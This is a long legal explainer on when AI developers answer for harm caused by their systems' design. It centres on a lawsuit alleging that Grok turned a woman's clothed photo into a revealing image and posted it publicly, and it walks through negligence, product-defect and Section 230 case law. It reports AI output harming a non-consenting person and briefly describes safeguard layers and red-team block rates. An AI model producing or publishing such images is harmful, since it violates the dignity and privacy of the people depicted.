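# Liability for how AI systems are designed and instructed: system prompts, content rules and foreseeable misuse

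## What a system prompt is, and what a claimant must prove

Liability for the design of AI systems concerns when the company behind a chatbot or image generator must compensate people harmed by its output. Since 2024, claimants, mostly in the United States, have sued developers over how they trained their systems, which safeguards they left out and what system prompts they wrote. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written by the developer or another company that deploys the model, which the model receives before the user's message. A content policy is the developer's wider set of rules on what a system may produce, and a safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful output. Courts have decided few of these cases, and much of what the public knows about them is one side's allegations.

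The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a California federal court on January 23, 2026, describes a typical dispute. A South Carolina woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that she posted a fully clothed picture of herself on the social network X on January 2. She says that the next morning she found that Grok, the chatbot that the company xAI runs on X, had altered it at another user's request to show her in a revealing bikini and had posted the result publicly. Doe says X at first refused to remove the picture, then took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She says she lost about five hours' pay dealing with it.

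Doe sued xAI but not the user. That makes the case hard, because the user chose the victim and typed the request, and xAI's staff may not have known about either. Her claim depends on xAI's earlier decisions about how Grok would respond to such a request.

### From the request to the published picture

The earliest of those decisions concerns training data, the images from which a model learns. A model that has learned from few sexual images is less likely to generate them. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its data, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for its image generator. Doe alleges that xAI skipped industry-standard filtering. Only the developer can make this choice, and changing it later requires training again, because a new data filter has no effect on a model that has already learned from the old data.

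Refusal training comes after the basic training. A developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has it write its own and scores them, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If refusing a request to undress a stranger scores well, the model will tend to refuse. The developer also chooses which answers score well, and changing that choice requires more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, reports that the company had released five major updates to the model in roughly a year, each with new training of this kind.

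Training is also an imprecise way to enforce a rule. OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, and concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training may lag behind the written rules and can even teach behaviour that conflicts with them. A claimant therefore cannot assume that a product follows its developer's published rules.

The system prompt is much quicker to change than the model itself. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a text that Claude's apps use at the start of every conversation and that the company updates periodically. When OpenAI decided on a Sunday that an update had made its model too flattering, it edited the system prompt that night, which by its own account removed much of the problem. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Such quick changes can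 also cause harm. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed a run of political statements by Grok on an "unauthorized modification" that someone had made to its system prompt in the early hours of May 14, 2025.

The company that trained a model does not always write its system prompt. Many businesses rent a model through an API, a connection for other companies' software, and write their own instructions for it. Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its own apps do not apply to models used this way. OpenAI ranks its own hard rules first, and neither the business nor the user can override them. Below those rules, the business's instructions generally outrank the user's, and either may change certain defaults. Someone harmed by a rented model has to work out who wrote, or failed to write, the instruction she is complaining about. Doe does not have that problem, because xAI both built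 Grok and published the system prompt she relies on.

Filters are separate from the image model. In OpenAI's system, a language model checks each request against company policy before the image generator receives it. A second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, then checks the text and any photographs going in, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The first two checks are request filters and the third is an output classifier. The developer sets the policy they apply and can tighten it without retraining the image generator, though a developer with no filter must first build one.

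OpenAI tested the whole system on requests it had written to provoke forbidden images. With the model it calls Sunburst, the system blocked 89.1% of the sexual requests, produced a harmless picture for 10.4% and let a forbidden image through for 0.52%. Across all categories, it blocked only 21.9% of requests and produced a harmless picture for 77.0%. So for the kind of request in Doe's case, protection came mostly from blocking. These results are weak proof of what xAI could have done in January, because they date from September 2026, eight months after the picture of Doe, and come from OpenAI's own fixed test set, with automated labels that may contain errors. However, OpenAI says it has used such classifiers since it launched image generation in GPT-4o in 2025, and Doe cites earlier documents from OpenAI and Google to the same effect.

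Publication is the last layer. Most image tools show a picture to the person who asked for it, but Grok posted its pictures publicly on X from its own account. Posting them was a product decision, which a company can change without changing the model. Doe recounts that xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers on January 8, five days after she found her picture. At this layer, she objects that Grok posted such pictures publicly at all and that xAI gave it no means of deleting its own posts when the person in them complained.

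### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Doe must prove that xAI owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that she suffered damage that the law compensates. She pleads a duty towards the people whose photographs Grok alters, whether or not they use Grok. On causation, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, the state's model jury instruction for carelessly designed products, requires only that the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. That wording allows for more than one cause. Doe needs this because the user was also a cause.

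For breach, American lawyers often turn to a formula that the appeals judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Hand reasoned that the care an owner owes depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is lacking when

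B < P × L

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the harm it guarded against, discounted by how likely that harm was. The barge's owner was itself claiming compensation, so the formula worked against it, and it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand kept the ruling narrow. An attendant "must go ashore at times", he wrote, and the court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the man had an excuse.

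If the precaution is an output classifier, B is the cost of building and running it, plus the value of the legitimate pictures it would block by mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that B is $2 million a year and that the classifier would stop 10,000 harmful pictures a year. If each picture does $1,000 of harm, the expected harm is $10 million, which is more than B, so leaving the classifier out is careless. If each does $100 of harm, the total is $1 million, and the developer has a defence. Doe's loss of earnings was small, so the result depends heavily on how many other people Grok made such pictures of and how a jury values distress and humiliation.

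Real cases seldom offer such exact numbers. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame for what AI systems do, argues that internal risk assessments could supply them, because a developer that has estimated how often its system will fail, and how badly, has already written down P and L. This seems right, but it makes it easier to prove a case against careful companies. If a developer never studied the risk, a claimant has fewer documents to find and must use other evidence to show that the developer should have known.

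### Strict product liability and its three kinds of defect

Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. She must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused her harm and that she suffered damage. The classic American statement of the rule is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which most states have followed. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, adopted it in 1965. The section makes a seller liable even if the seller took "all possible care", as the text in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* shows.

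An AI system fits this rule awkwardly. The law firm Morrison Foerster observes in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. Section 402A also covers physical harm to a user or consumer, or to that person's property, whereas Doe was not using Grok and claims for lost time, distress and damage to her reputation. California law has extended protection beyond the person using the product. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) includes bystanders among the people whom product liability protects, and a California appeal court held in 2017 that a product's users include anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable. The absence of physical injury therefore looks like a greater weakness in Doe's strict liability claim than the fact that she was not using Grok.

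The Institute's *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 defines three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, as when one bolt on one truck leaves the factory below specification. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a case about a pickup truck whose rear axle came loose, the Texas Supreme Court threw out a verdict of $215,380 because the trial judge had never asked the jury whether the part deviated from Ford's plans. Doe pleads a manufacturing defect as a fallback, but the claim is difficult to apply to Grok because every user of a given version gets the same model and instructions, so any flaw in them is common to all. Her better argument might be that xAI intended Grok to refuse such requests and that her picture departed from that plan, but this is hard to reconcile with her main case, that the plan permitted it.

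A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A claim based on one offers little to someone in Doe's position, because only the user who wanted the picture would have seen a notice on the screen.

That leaves design defect, a flaw in the plan that every unit shares. The Supreme Court of California gave claimants two ways to prove one in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) applies this test to a product "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way", so a user's bad purpose does not by itself defeat the claim. Jurors rely on their own experience and generally hear no expert testimony on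 what consumers expect. The judge must first decide whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances, and the product's complexity alone does not rule that out. An image tool is an odd case because the person operating it got what he wanted. Doe would have to persuade a jury that ordinary consumers expect such a tool not to undress strangers. Many jurors would probably agree, though a court might find the question too far from everyday experience to put to them.

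The other route is the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit. Under this test, a design is defective when its avoidable risks outweigh the cost of avoiding them. The *Restatement (Third)* frames this around a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version that would have reduced or avoided the harm. By most readings the claimant has to prove one, a requirement that CALI notes has been controversial. In California, by contrast, once the claimant has shown that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the product is not defective. This matters a good deal for AI because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about what other designs would have cost.

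A claimant can draw alternative designs from the layers of the system. Doe lists filtered training data, expert attempts to break the safeguards before release, a request filter, better instructions in the system prompt and an output classifier. For most of these, she asserts that the pictures would never have existed if xAI had used that measure. She probably cannot prove this, since OpenAI's full set of safeguards still let some forbidden images through in testing, but she does not have to prove that much. *Operational Agency* takes a similar view of the law and treats the availability of a feasible, less risky filter as itself evidence of a defect.

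The *Restatement (Third)* judges a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. That is easier to establish for a truck than for a system prompt, which a company can rewrite overnight, so a claimant has to establish which version was in force when the harm occurred. The Federal Rules of Evidence bar her from using a later fix to prove a defect or negligence, but she may use it to show that a fix was feasible if the developer disputes that.

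By this point the strict claim looks much like the negligence claim, since both weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that strict liability has generally drifted towards negligence in cases about design and warnings, and a California appeal court said in 1998 that in design cases "no practical difference exists" between them. Some differences remain. Under *Barker*, the jury judges the product rather than the maker's conduct, and the shift in the burden of proof can decide a case in which neither side can show exactly why a model acted as it did.

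### Why claimants attack the design

Doe sues for defamation and for the use of her likeness, which are claims about the picture itself. She also brings design claims, largely because of Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information supplied by someone else. According to the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review, people harmed by sexual deepfakes have usually been able to recover only from the individuals who made them, because courts have held that the statute protects the platforms. A claim that the company built a defective product concerns the company's own act, though a court may not accept that description.

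Focusing on the missing filter also has a practical advantage. The developer can blame a single picture on the person who requested it, but the filter was missing for everyone before anyone typed a request. This also helps Doe argue that thousands of women have the same claim and that one court should hear them together.

Causation is harder to prove when a claimant challenges a system's design than when she challenges an output, which she needs only to produce. She must identify a decision inside the company and show that a different decision would have made a difference to her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of advanced AI, warns that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and that responsibility is spread among developers, application builders, deployers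 and users.

### What surviving a motion to dismiss establishes

An American civil case starts with a complaint, which sets out unproven allegations. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California's state courts), arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, would not support a claim. If the case survives, the parties enter discovery, in which each can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Either side may then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no real dispute of fact remains. Any remaining claims go to trial, where the claimant must generally show that her account is more likely than not to be true, and the loser can appeal. In a proposed class action such as Doe's, the judge must also decide whether Doe may represent the rest of the class. The parties can settle at any stage, in which case no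 court rules on the merits.

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. A ruling in her favour therefore establishes only that the law might give her a remedy if she proves those allegations. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a design claim against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge treated its app as a product so far as the claim arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Morrison Foerster reported. The judge did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death at issue, and the ruling does not bind other trial judges.

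Such a ruling still helps a claimant a great deal, because discovery follows. The developer holds the old versions of a system prompt, the internal test results and the emails about a filter it never built, and a design claim can hardly succeed without them. The prospect of handing them over also gives a company a reason to settle.

Procedural rulings establish even less. In late September 2026, a California federal judge declined to pause a proposed class action by women over Grok's sexual deepfakes or transfer it to Texas, Law360 reported in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The judge did not decide whether xAI had done anything wrong.

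## When a maker answers for misuse: the law before software

Doe's claim against xAI depends on how far a company is responsible for what its customer chose to do. American courts addressed that question through much of the twentieth century in cases about cars, power tools, lighters and guns. At first, a maker could often defeat a claim by showing that the product was not being used as intended. Most courts now expect makers to account for foreseeable misuse in their designs, though they hesitate to hold a company liable for a stranger's deliberate crime.

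### From intended use to foreseeable use

Early in the twentieth century, the maker of an ordinary product generally owed a duty of care only to its immediate buyer. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer and was driving it at eight miles an hour when a wheel made of defective wood crumbled and the car threw him out. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, pointed out that the dealer was the one person who would almost certainly not use the car. He held that a maker also owes care to people other than its immediate buyer if it knows that a badly made product will probably endanger them and that they will use it without testing it again.

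That reasoning helps Doe answer the objection that she never dealt with xAI, but it helps less with the user's part in her injury. Cardozo required a danger that was "not merely possible, but probable", and he left open whether a component maker would be liable when someone else also had to fail before anyone got hurt.

California's move to strict liability also left open whether makers must answer for misuse. William Greenman was turning a piece of wood into a chalice on a Shopsmith home power tool when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. His experts blamed inadequate set screws. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, upheld the jury's award of $65,000 and ruled that Greenman did not need to prove carelessness or a broken promise. But Traynor described the facts narrowly, saying that Greenman had been using the tool "in a way it was intended to be used".

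Car makers were already relying on the same idea in negligence cases. In 1962, a Texas appeal court ruled for General Motors in a case about an ignition switch that let a driver remove the key with the engine running. The court would not presume that the company should have expected drivers to break state law by leaving a running car unattended. A federal judge in Texas then rejected a claim on behalf of a child who had ridden a bicycle into the protruding fins of a parked Dodge. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if the maker could foresee them.

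### Designing for the crash

Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision pushed the steering column into his head. The steering shaft ran unbroken from just ahead of the front tyres to directly in front of the driver. Larsen claimed that this design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car safer in a collision, and the trial judge agreed.

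Gibson (1968), in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, reversed that decision for a federal appeals court. He reasoned that cars are made for travelling on roads, and that nobody can use them that way without some risk of collision. He cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A maker that knows this cannot escape liability by saying it never intended the crash. Gibson applied the rule to collisions "with or without fault of the user".

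Lawyers call this the crashworthiness doctrine, or the "second collision" doctrine, after the occupant's collision with the inside of the car. Under Gibson's ruling, a maker need not build an accident-proof car, and it pays only for the part of the injury that a reasonable design would have prevented. If a crash would have broken a driver's arm in any car and a bad steering column added a head injury, the maker pays only for the head injury. General Motors objected that juries could not separate the two, but Gibson thought they could, since they already divided losses in other kinds of case. He was deciding whether Larsen could go to trial, so he assumed the car was defective without finding that it was.

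A developer could try to use that limit in its defence. If the user could easily have made the same picture with another tool, xAI might argue that Grok added little to Doe's injury. Her best answer is probably that Grok also posted the picture publicly, which another image tool would not have done.

Other courts followed Larsen's case, and the court that had decided *Evans* abandoned that decision in 1977. In *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc.*, a federal appeals court allowed a claim by a bystander injured by a parked Volkswagen bus, because the company could foresee that owners would park where children were playing. This ruling is hard to reconcile with the decision about the Dodge's fins.

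California brought foreseeable misuse into strict liability in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp.* (Sullivan, 1972). A collision forced a bakery driver's van off the road, a porous metal catch broke, and the bread trays behind him threw him through the windscreen. The seller argued that it had built the van for "normal" driving. The court answered that makers must take accidents into account, but agreed that strict liability should not extend to a use nobody could reasonably foresee.

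*Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), which set out California's two tests for a design defect, also turned partly on this distinction. The regular operator of a high-lift loader stayed away from work because he thought that day's lifts, on sloping ground, were too dangerous. Ray Barker, his inexperienced replacement, was injured by falling lumber as he ran from the machine. The makers blamed his lack of skill and his misuse of the loader. The trial judge told the jurors to consider the loader's "intended use", and they found for the makers by ten votes to two. Tobriner overturned the verdict, explaining that the jurors might have thought that nobody intended a novice to operate the loader, when they should have asked whether the makers could reasonably have foreseen that one would.

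After these cases, a maker is liable when a defect causes injury during intended use, as with Greenman's lathe, or during foreseeable misuse. Unforeseeable misuse is still a defence, and *Product Liability and Safety* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026) lists it as a complete bar to recovery. A third party's deliberate crime is a separate case, because a court may excuse the maker even when the crime was foreseeable.

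### How much misuse a design must allow for

Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a claimant must show both that a reasonable alternative design would have "reduced or avoided" the foreseeable risks and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe", so proving that a safer version existed is not enough on its own. *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015) quotes the published wording.

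According to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, the comments to section 2 extend a maker's responsibility to foreseeable "misuse, alteration, and modification". Misuse can also show that the product was not defective or that a defect did not cause the injury, and it can reduce what a claimant who misused the product recovers. Doe did not use Grok, so reducing her recovery for misuse would be hard to justify.

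Courts have struggled to say which misuse is foreseeable. The magazine's examples, taken from a treatise by David Owen, include teenagers who poured cologne on a candle to scent it, which a court thought foreseeable, and someone who hurled a beer bottle at a utility pole, which a court did not. Courts have disagreed about whether it was foreseeable that young people would rock a vending machine until it fell and killed them. One judge wrote that foreseeability does not extend to "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination", which is sensible but gives a designer little guidance.

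Misuse also becomes easier to foresee as reports of it accumulate. This matters more for an online service than for a vending machine, because the company can see requests as they arrive and can often change the product within a day. A developer might credibly say that it failed to predict a new kind of abuse, but that would be harder to claim after the first wave.

Even foreseeable misuse may not make a design defective. Hecht's opinion in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak* (2015) concerned a worker who died when colleagues tried to move a portable lift while he was high up in it, against the lift's instructions. The Texas Supreme Court accepted that the company could have foreseen this and that there was some evidence of a safer design, but ruled for the company because the danger was obvious and such accidents were extremely rare. A developer whose model produces forbidden images in volume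 could not easily argue that the misuse was rare.

The intended customer also matters. In *Hernandez v. Tokai Corp.* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that a cigarette lighter intended only for adults could be defective for lacking a child-resistant mechanism, if a safer design was available and the lighter was unreasonably dangerous when judged with its intended adult users in mind. Selling the lighter only for adult use therefore did not defeat the claim, but the jury could consider what adults would lose if the lighter were harder to operate.

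Whether a safer alternative exists can depend on how a court describes the product. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) reproduces an example from the Restatement about a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets. If the court describes the product as a toy gun, one that fires soft gelatin pellets is a safer alternative. If the court describes it as a realistic gun that fires hard pellets, no alternative exists, because the buyer wants the dangerous feature. The Restatement's comments allow a court to find such a toy defective anyway if its danger is extreme and its social value negligible.

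A developer that sells permissiveness as a feature could likewise argue that a filter would turn its image generator into a different product. A court could reply that the relevant product is an image generator, and that other developers sell one with a filter. The second description seems better for Doe's case, since an image generator that blocks requests to undress real people can still do nearly everything else users want from it.

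Not all states follow the Restatement. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt section 2(b) in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), so the state's courts do not have to apply it. The EU's 2024 product liability directive requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use.

Whether a maker is liable for an altered product is also disputed. Section 402A, the older American rule, covers a product only if it reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court excused the maker of a plastic-moulding machine after an employer cut a hole in the machine's safety gate, even though the maker had reason to know about the practice. The court thought a maker should not have to design against someone who deliberately defeats a working safeguard. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it held that a maker may still have to warn people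 about the danger of removing a guard.

### When the misuse is a crime

A superseding cause is a later act that a court treats as ending the earlier actor's responsibility. The Kentucky case of *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910) shows the traditional approach. A railway tank car derailed and spilled gasoline into a street, where a man struck a match and set off an explosion. The railway's liability depended on his intent. The court said the railway could be liable for the injuries if he had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because it had no duty to anticipate arson.

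Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* makes an important exception to that approach. A third party's act, even a deliberate crime, does not relieve the earlier actor of liability if the likelihood of that act was one of the hazards that made the earlier conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on a building's front door cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was there to keep burglars out. Without the exception, the duty to fix the lock would not help a tenant in the situation it was meant for.

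A maker's liability can depend on which hazard made its product dangerous. In *Stahlecker v. Ford Motor Co.* (2003), a woman's allegedly defective tyre failed at night and left her stranded, and a man who found her there murdered her. The Nebraska Supreme Court refused to hold the car and tyre makers responsible. A bad tyre is dangerous because it can cause a crash, and the murder was a different kind of danger.

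In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), an entertainer in Reno wore an oversized caricature mask of George Bush. He said that someone pushed him and that the mask's weight injured his neck as he fell. He argued that the mask should have had a harness. The Nevada Supreme Court sent the case back for trial because a jury could find that the maker should have expected someone to shove a performer dressed as a politician. Although the push was deliberate, it led to the kind of injury that a harness should prevent.

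A maker can avoid liability even for misuse that its safeguards were meant to prevent. After a woman died in 1986 from a Tylenol capsule that someone had laced with cyanide, her family sued the manufacturer over its packaging. Tampering was the hazard the packaging was supposed to address, but the manufacturer won in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) because it had used more tamper-resistant features than federal rules required and no package could stop every determined poisoner.

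Doe's theory fits the exception well. A filter against sexual images of real people is meant to stop users from requesting them, so the risk of such requests makes omitting the filter careless. On this reasoning, AI developers who blame the user must also argue that their precautions were reasonable, or that the user got around them in a way they could not have expected.

### Why gun makers usually won

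Gun makers are the obvious comparison because they know that some buyers will use their products for crime. Courts mostly rejected claims that an ordinary gun is defective, since a gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger is working as designed. But in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), a case brought after a robber shot a grocery worker, Maryland's highest court allowed claims over "Saturday Night Specials", cheap and easily hidden handguns that it considered useful mainly to criminals. The state legislature abolished that liability three years later.

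Claims based on careless marketing also mostly failed. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed the victims no duty, partly because the makers were far removed from the criminals and had little control over them. The same year, in *Merrill v. Navegar*, the California Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim by victims of a gunman who had killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower. The court relied on a state statute that barred courts from weighing a gun's benefits against its risks. The legislature then repealed that statute.

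In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers over crimes others commit with their products. The act has an exception for design defects, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, courts must treat that act as the sole legal cause. The statute thus makes the crime a superseding cause, and the exception in section 449 cannot apply.

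Some claims survived under another exception, which covers makers that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. The Connecticut Supreme Court applied it in 2019 to let families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting sue over the marketing of the rifle. The maker's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. A related argument by Mexico failed in 2025 because the US Supreme Court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal sales.

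These defeats are weaker precedents for AI developers than they appear. The Act protects only the gun trade. A gun also fires the same way in a robbery as in target practice, whereas an image generator can refuse one request and accept the next. The remoteness that helped Beretta is largely missing when a developer handles each request on its own computers.

### Warnings and contractual bans

Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and severely injured him. A label on the tyre warned never to do this, and the maker's lawyer called it "an obvious misuse of the tire" before the Texas Supreme Court (argument transcript, *Uniroyal v. Martinez*, 1996). But other companies had already adopted a safer design for the bead, the edge of the tyre that grips the rim, and there was testimony that this design would have prevented the injury (Quimbee's case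 summary, *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*).

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court considered whether an adequate warning protects a maker that knew of a safer design, and upheld the judgment for Martinez. It followed the *Restatement (Third)*, under which a maker that can reasonably design out a significant risk may not simply warn about it. People forget, misread or ignore warnings, but a safer tire bead protects even careless mechanics.

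A warning counts for more when no safer design is feasible. The Restatement gives the example of a 21-year-old who dives into a shallow above-ground pool marked "DANGER—DO NOT DIVE" and slips on its vinyl bottom. If the experts agree that a less slippery lining was not available, the pool is not defective. In a similar case in 1983, however, New Jersey's Supreme Court would have let a jury decide that such pools were too dangerous to sell.

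AI developers usually go beyond warning against misuse and forbid it in their terms of service. A developer can cite the ban to argue that it did not intend the misuse, but lack of intent stopped being a complete defence when courts began asking whether a use was foreseeable. Traynor had already explained in Greenman's case that the law imposes strict liability regardless of contract, and that courts do not let a maker define the scope of its responsibility for defects. Doe's position on this point is even stronger than Greenman's, because she never agreed to the terms that the Grok user accepted.

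A written ban can help the claimant, because it shows that the company thought of the misuse it forbids. In Compliance Magazine raises the same worry about warnings. Punishing a developer for writing a sensible rule would be perverse, so courts should treat the ban as evidence of foresight and still require the claimant to prove that the design was inadequate. If the developer enforces the rule by blocking requests or closing accounts, the ban is also part of its safeguards and should count in its favour.

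### Mushrooms, charts and the limits of a product

These strict liability cases all concerned physical objects, but *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) concerned a reference book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two mushroom hunters relied on it to decide what was safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

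The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the book's paper and binding could be a product, but its ideas and their expression could not. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage authors and publishers from sharing them. The negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

The hunters had a good counterexample in aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products. In one such case, a chart for landing at Las Vegas showed two views that seemed to share a scale, although one covered three miles and the other fifteen. The court in *Winter* answered that charts are "highly technical tools" that a pilot uses directly, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result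 it was designed for.

A chatbot's answer about mushrooms looks much like the encyclopedia, so a claimant who argues only that the answer was wrong will probably meet the same objection. Doe's complaint about a missing filter is closer to the chart cases, because it concerns how a tool works. The negligence reasoning in *Winter* also applies poorly to chatbots, because a developer builds and runs the system that writes the answer, while Putnam only distributed a book that others had written.

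## Suing platforms over design instead of content, 1996 to 2026

The mushroom hunters lost because judges did not want to make publishers liable for the ideas in their books. Online services have a stronger defence in Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996. Where it applies, a court does not decide whether the company was careless or its product defective. Claimants have therefore spent two decades challenging how a service works instead of what its users posted, as the woman suing xAI over Grok now does.

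### What Section 230 protects

Before Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a website that tried to remove harmful posts risked liability for those it missed, so removing nothing was safer. In a November 2023 ruling in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that Congress wanted to end that incentive. The statute forbids courts to treat the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". It overrides inconsistent state law, including state rules on negligence and defective products.

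The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires three things for immunity under Section 230. The company must provide an interactive computer service, which covers practically any website or app. The claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must have come from someone else.

Most disputes concern the publisher element. Publishing includes deciding whether to post, withdraw, postpone or alter other people's material. Courts identify the duty the company allegedly broke and ask whether it could have met that duty without changing what its users posted. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), an aspiring model said that men had used a modelling website to lure her to a fake audition, where they assaulted her. She said the company that owned the website already knew of the scheme from an outside source. Her claim survived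 because the company could have warned her without removing or editing anything.

A platform that helps create information may count as its provider, because the statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the site's mandatory questions, which allegedly led to housing discrimination. It did protect an open box for "additional comments", which it considered a neutral tool because the site did nothing to encourage illegal answers there.

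A claimant therefore does better to leave the content out of her complaint. She will almost certainly lose if she argues that a site should have deleted a predator's messages. For the same injury, she can instead argue that the site should have checked its users' ages, which is a claim about the company's own conduct.

### MySpace and Grindr

At first this made little difference. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a thirteen-year-old girl had joined the site by claiming to be eighteen. A nineteen-year-old man later contacted her through it and sexually assaulted her when they met. Her mother argued that MySpace had a duty to take basic safety measures, such as verifying ages, to keep adults from reaching children. A federal appeals court held that this was really a claim about publishing other people's communications. Gonzalez Rogers later read that decision narrowly, as protecting MySpace from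 a duty to use age checks to keep children off the site, but not from every duty to check ages.

Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr in 2017 after his ex-boyfriend used fake profiles to impersonate him and send strangers to his home and workplace to ask for sex, as Bond (2026) recounts in *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era*. Herrick claimed that Grindr owed him a safer design. He objected that the app had no way to detect and block impersonators and that its location feature helped the men find him. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against him because his injury came from profiles and messages that his ex-boyfriend had written. The court considered the location feature a neutral tool, equally available to honest users and to the impersonator.

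Herrick would have had a respectable argument under the older product cases on foreseeable misuse and crime, but the courts dismissed his case under Section 230 before they had to consider that argument.

### A filter that measured speed

The first major success for the design theory came in a lawsuit over a car crash. Snapchat offered a "speed filter" that showed how fast a user was moving while recording a video. Many users allegedly believed that Snap, the app's maker, would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour, and Snap allegedly knew they believed this. Two boys died when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour, with the filter open on one of their phones.

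In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal of a claim by the boys' parents (Wardlaw, 2021). The parents claimed that Snap had a duty to take reasonable care that its product's usefulness outweighed its foreseeable dangers. Snap could have met this duty by removing Snapchat's speed filter, without altering anybody's post. The boys' wish to make a video to share did not matter, because the filter was dangerous whether or not they shared it. The court decided only that Section 230 did not bar the claim.

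The digital rights group EFF stressed that the decision was limited, since the parents could not have held Snap liable for publishing other users' videos of dangerous driving, even if those videos had encouraged the boys. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a longtime defender of Section 230, saw two possible readings. One was that Section 230 never applies to a claim of defective design. He thought it more likely that the statute still applies when the alleged defect causes harm through other people's content.

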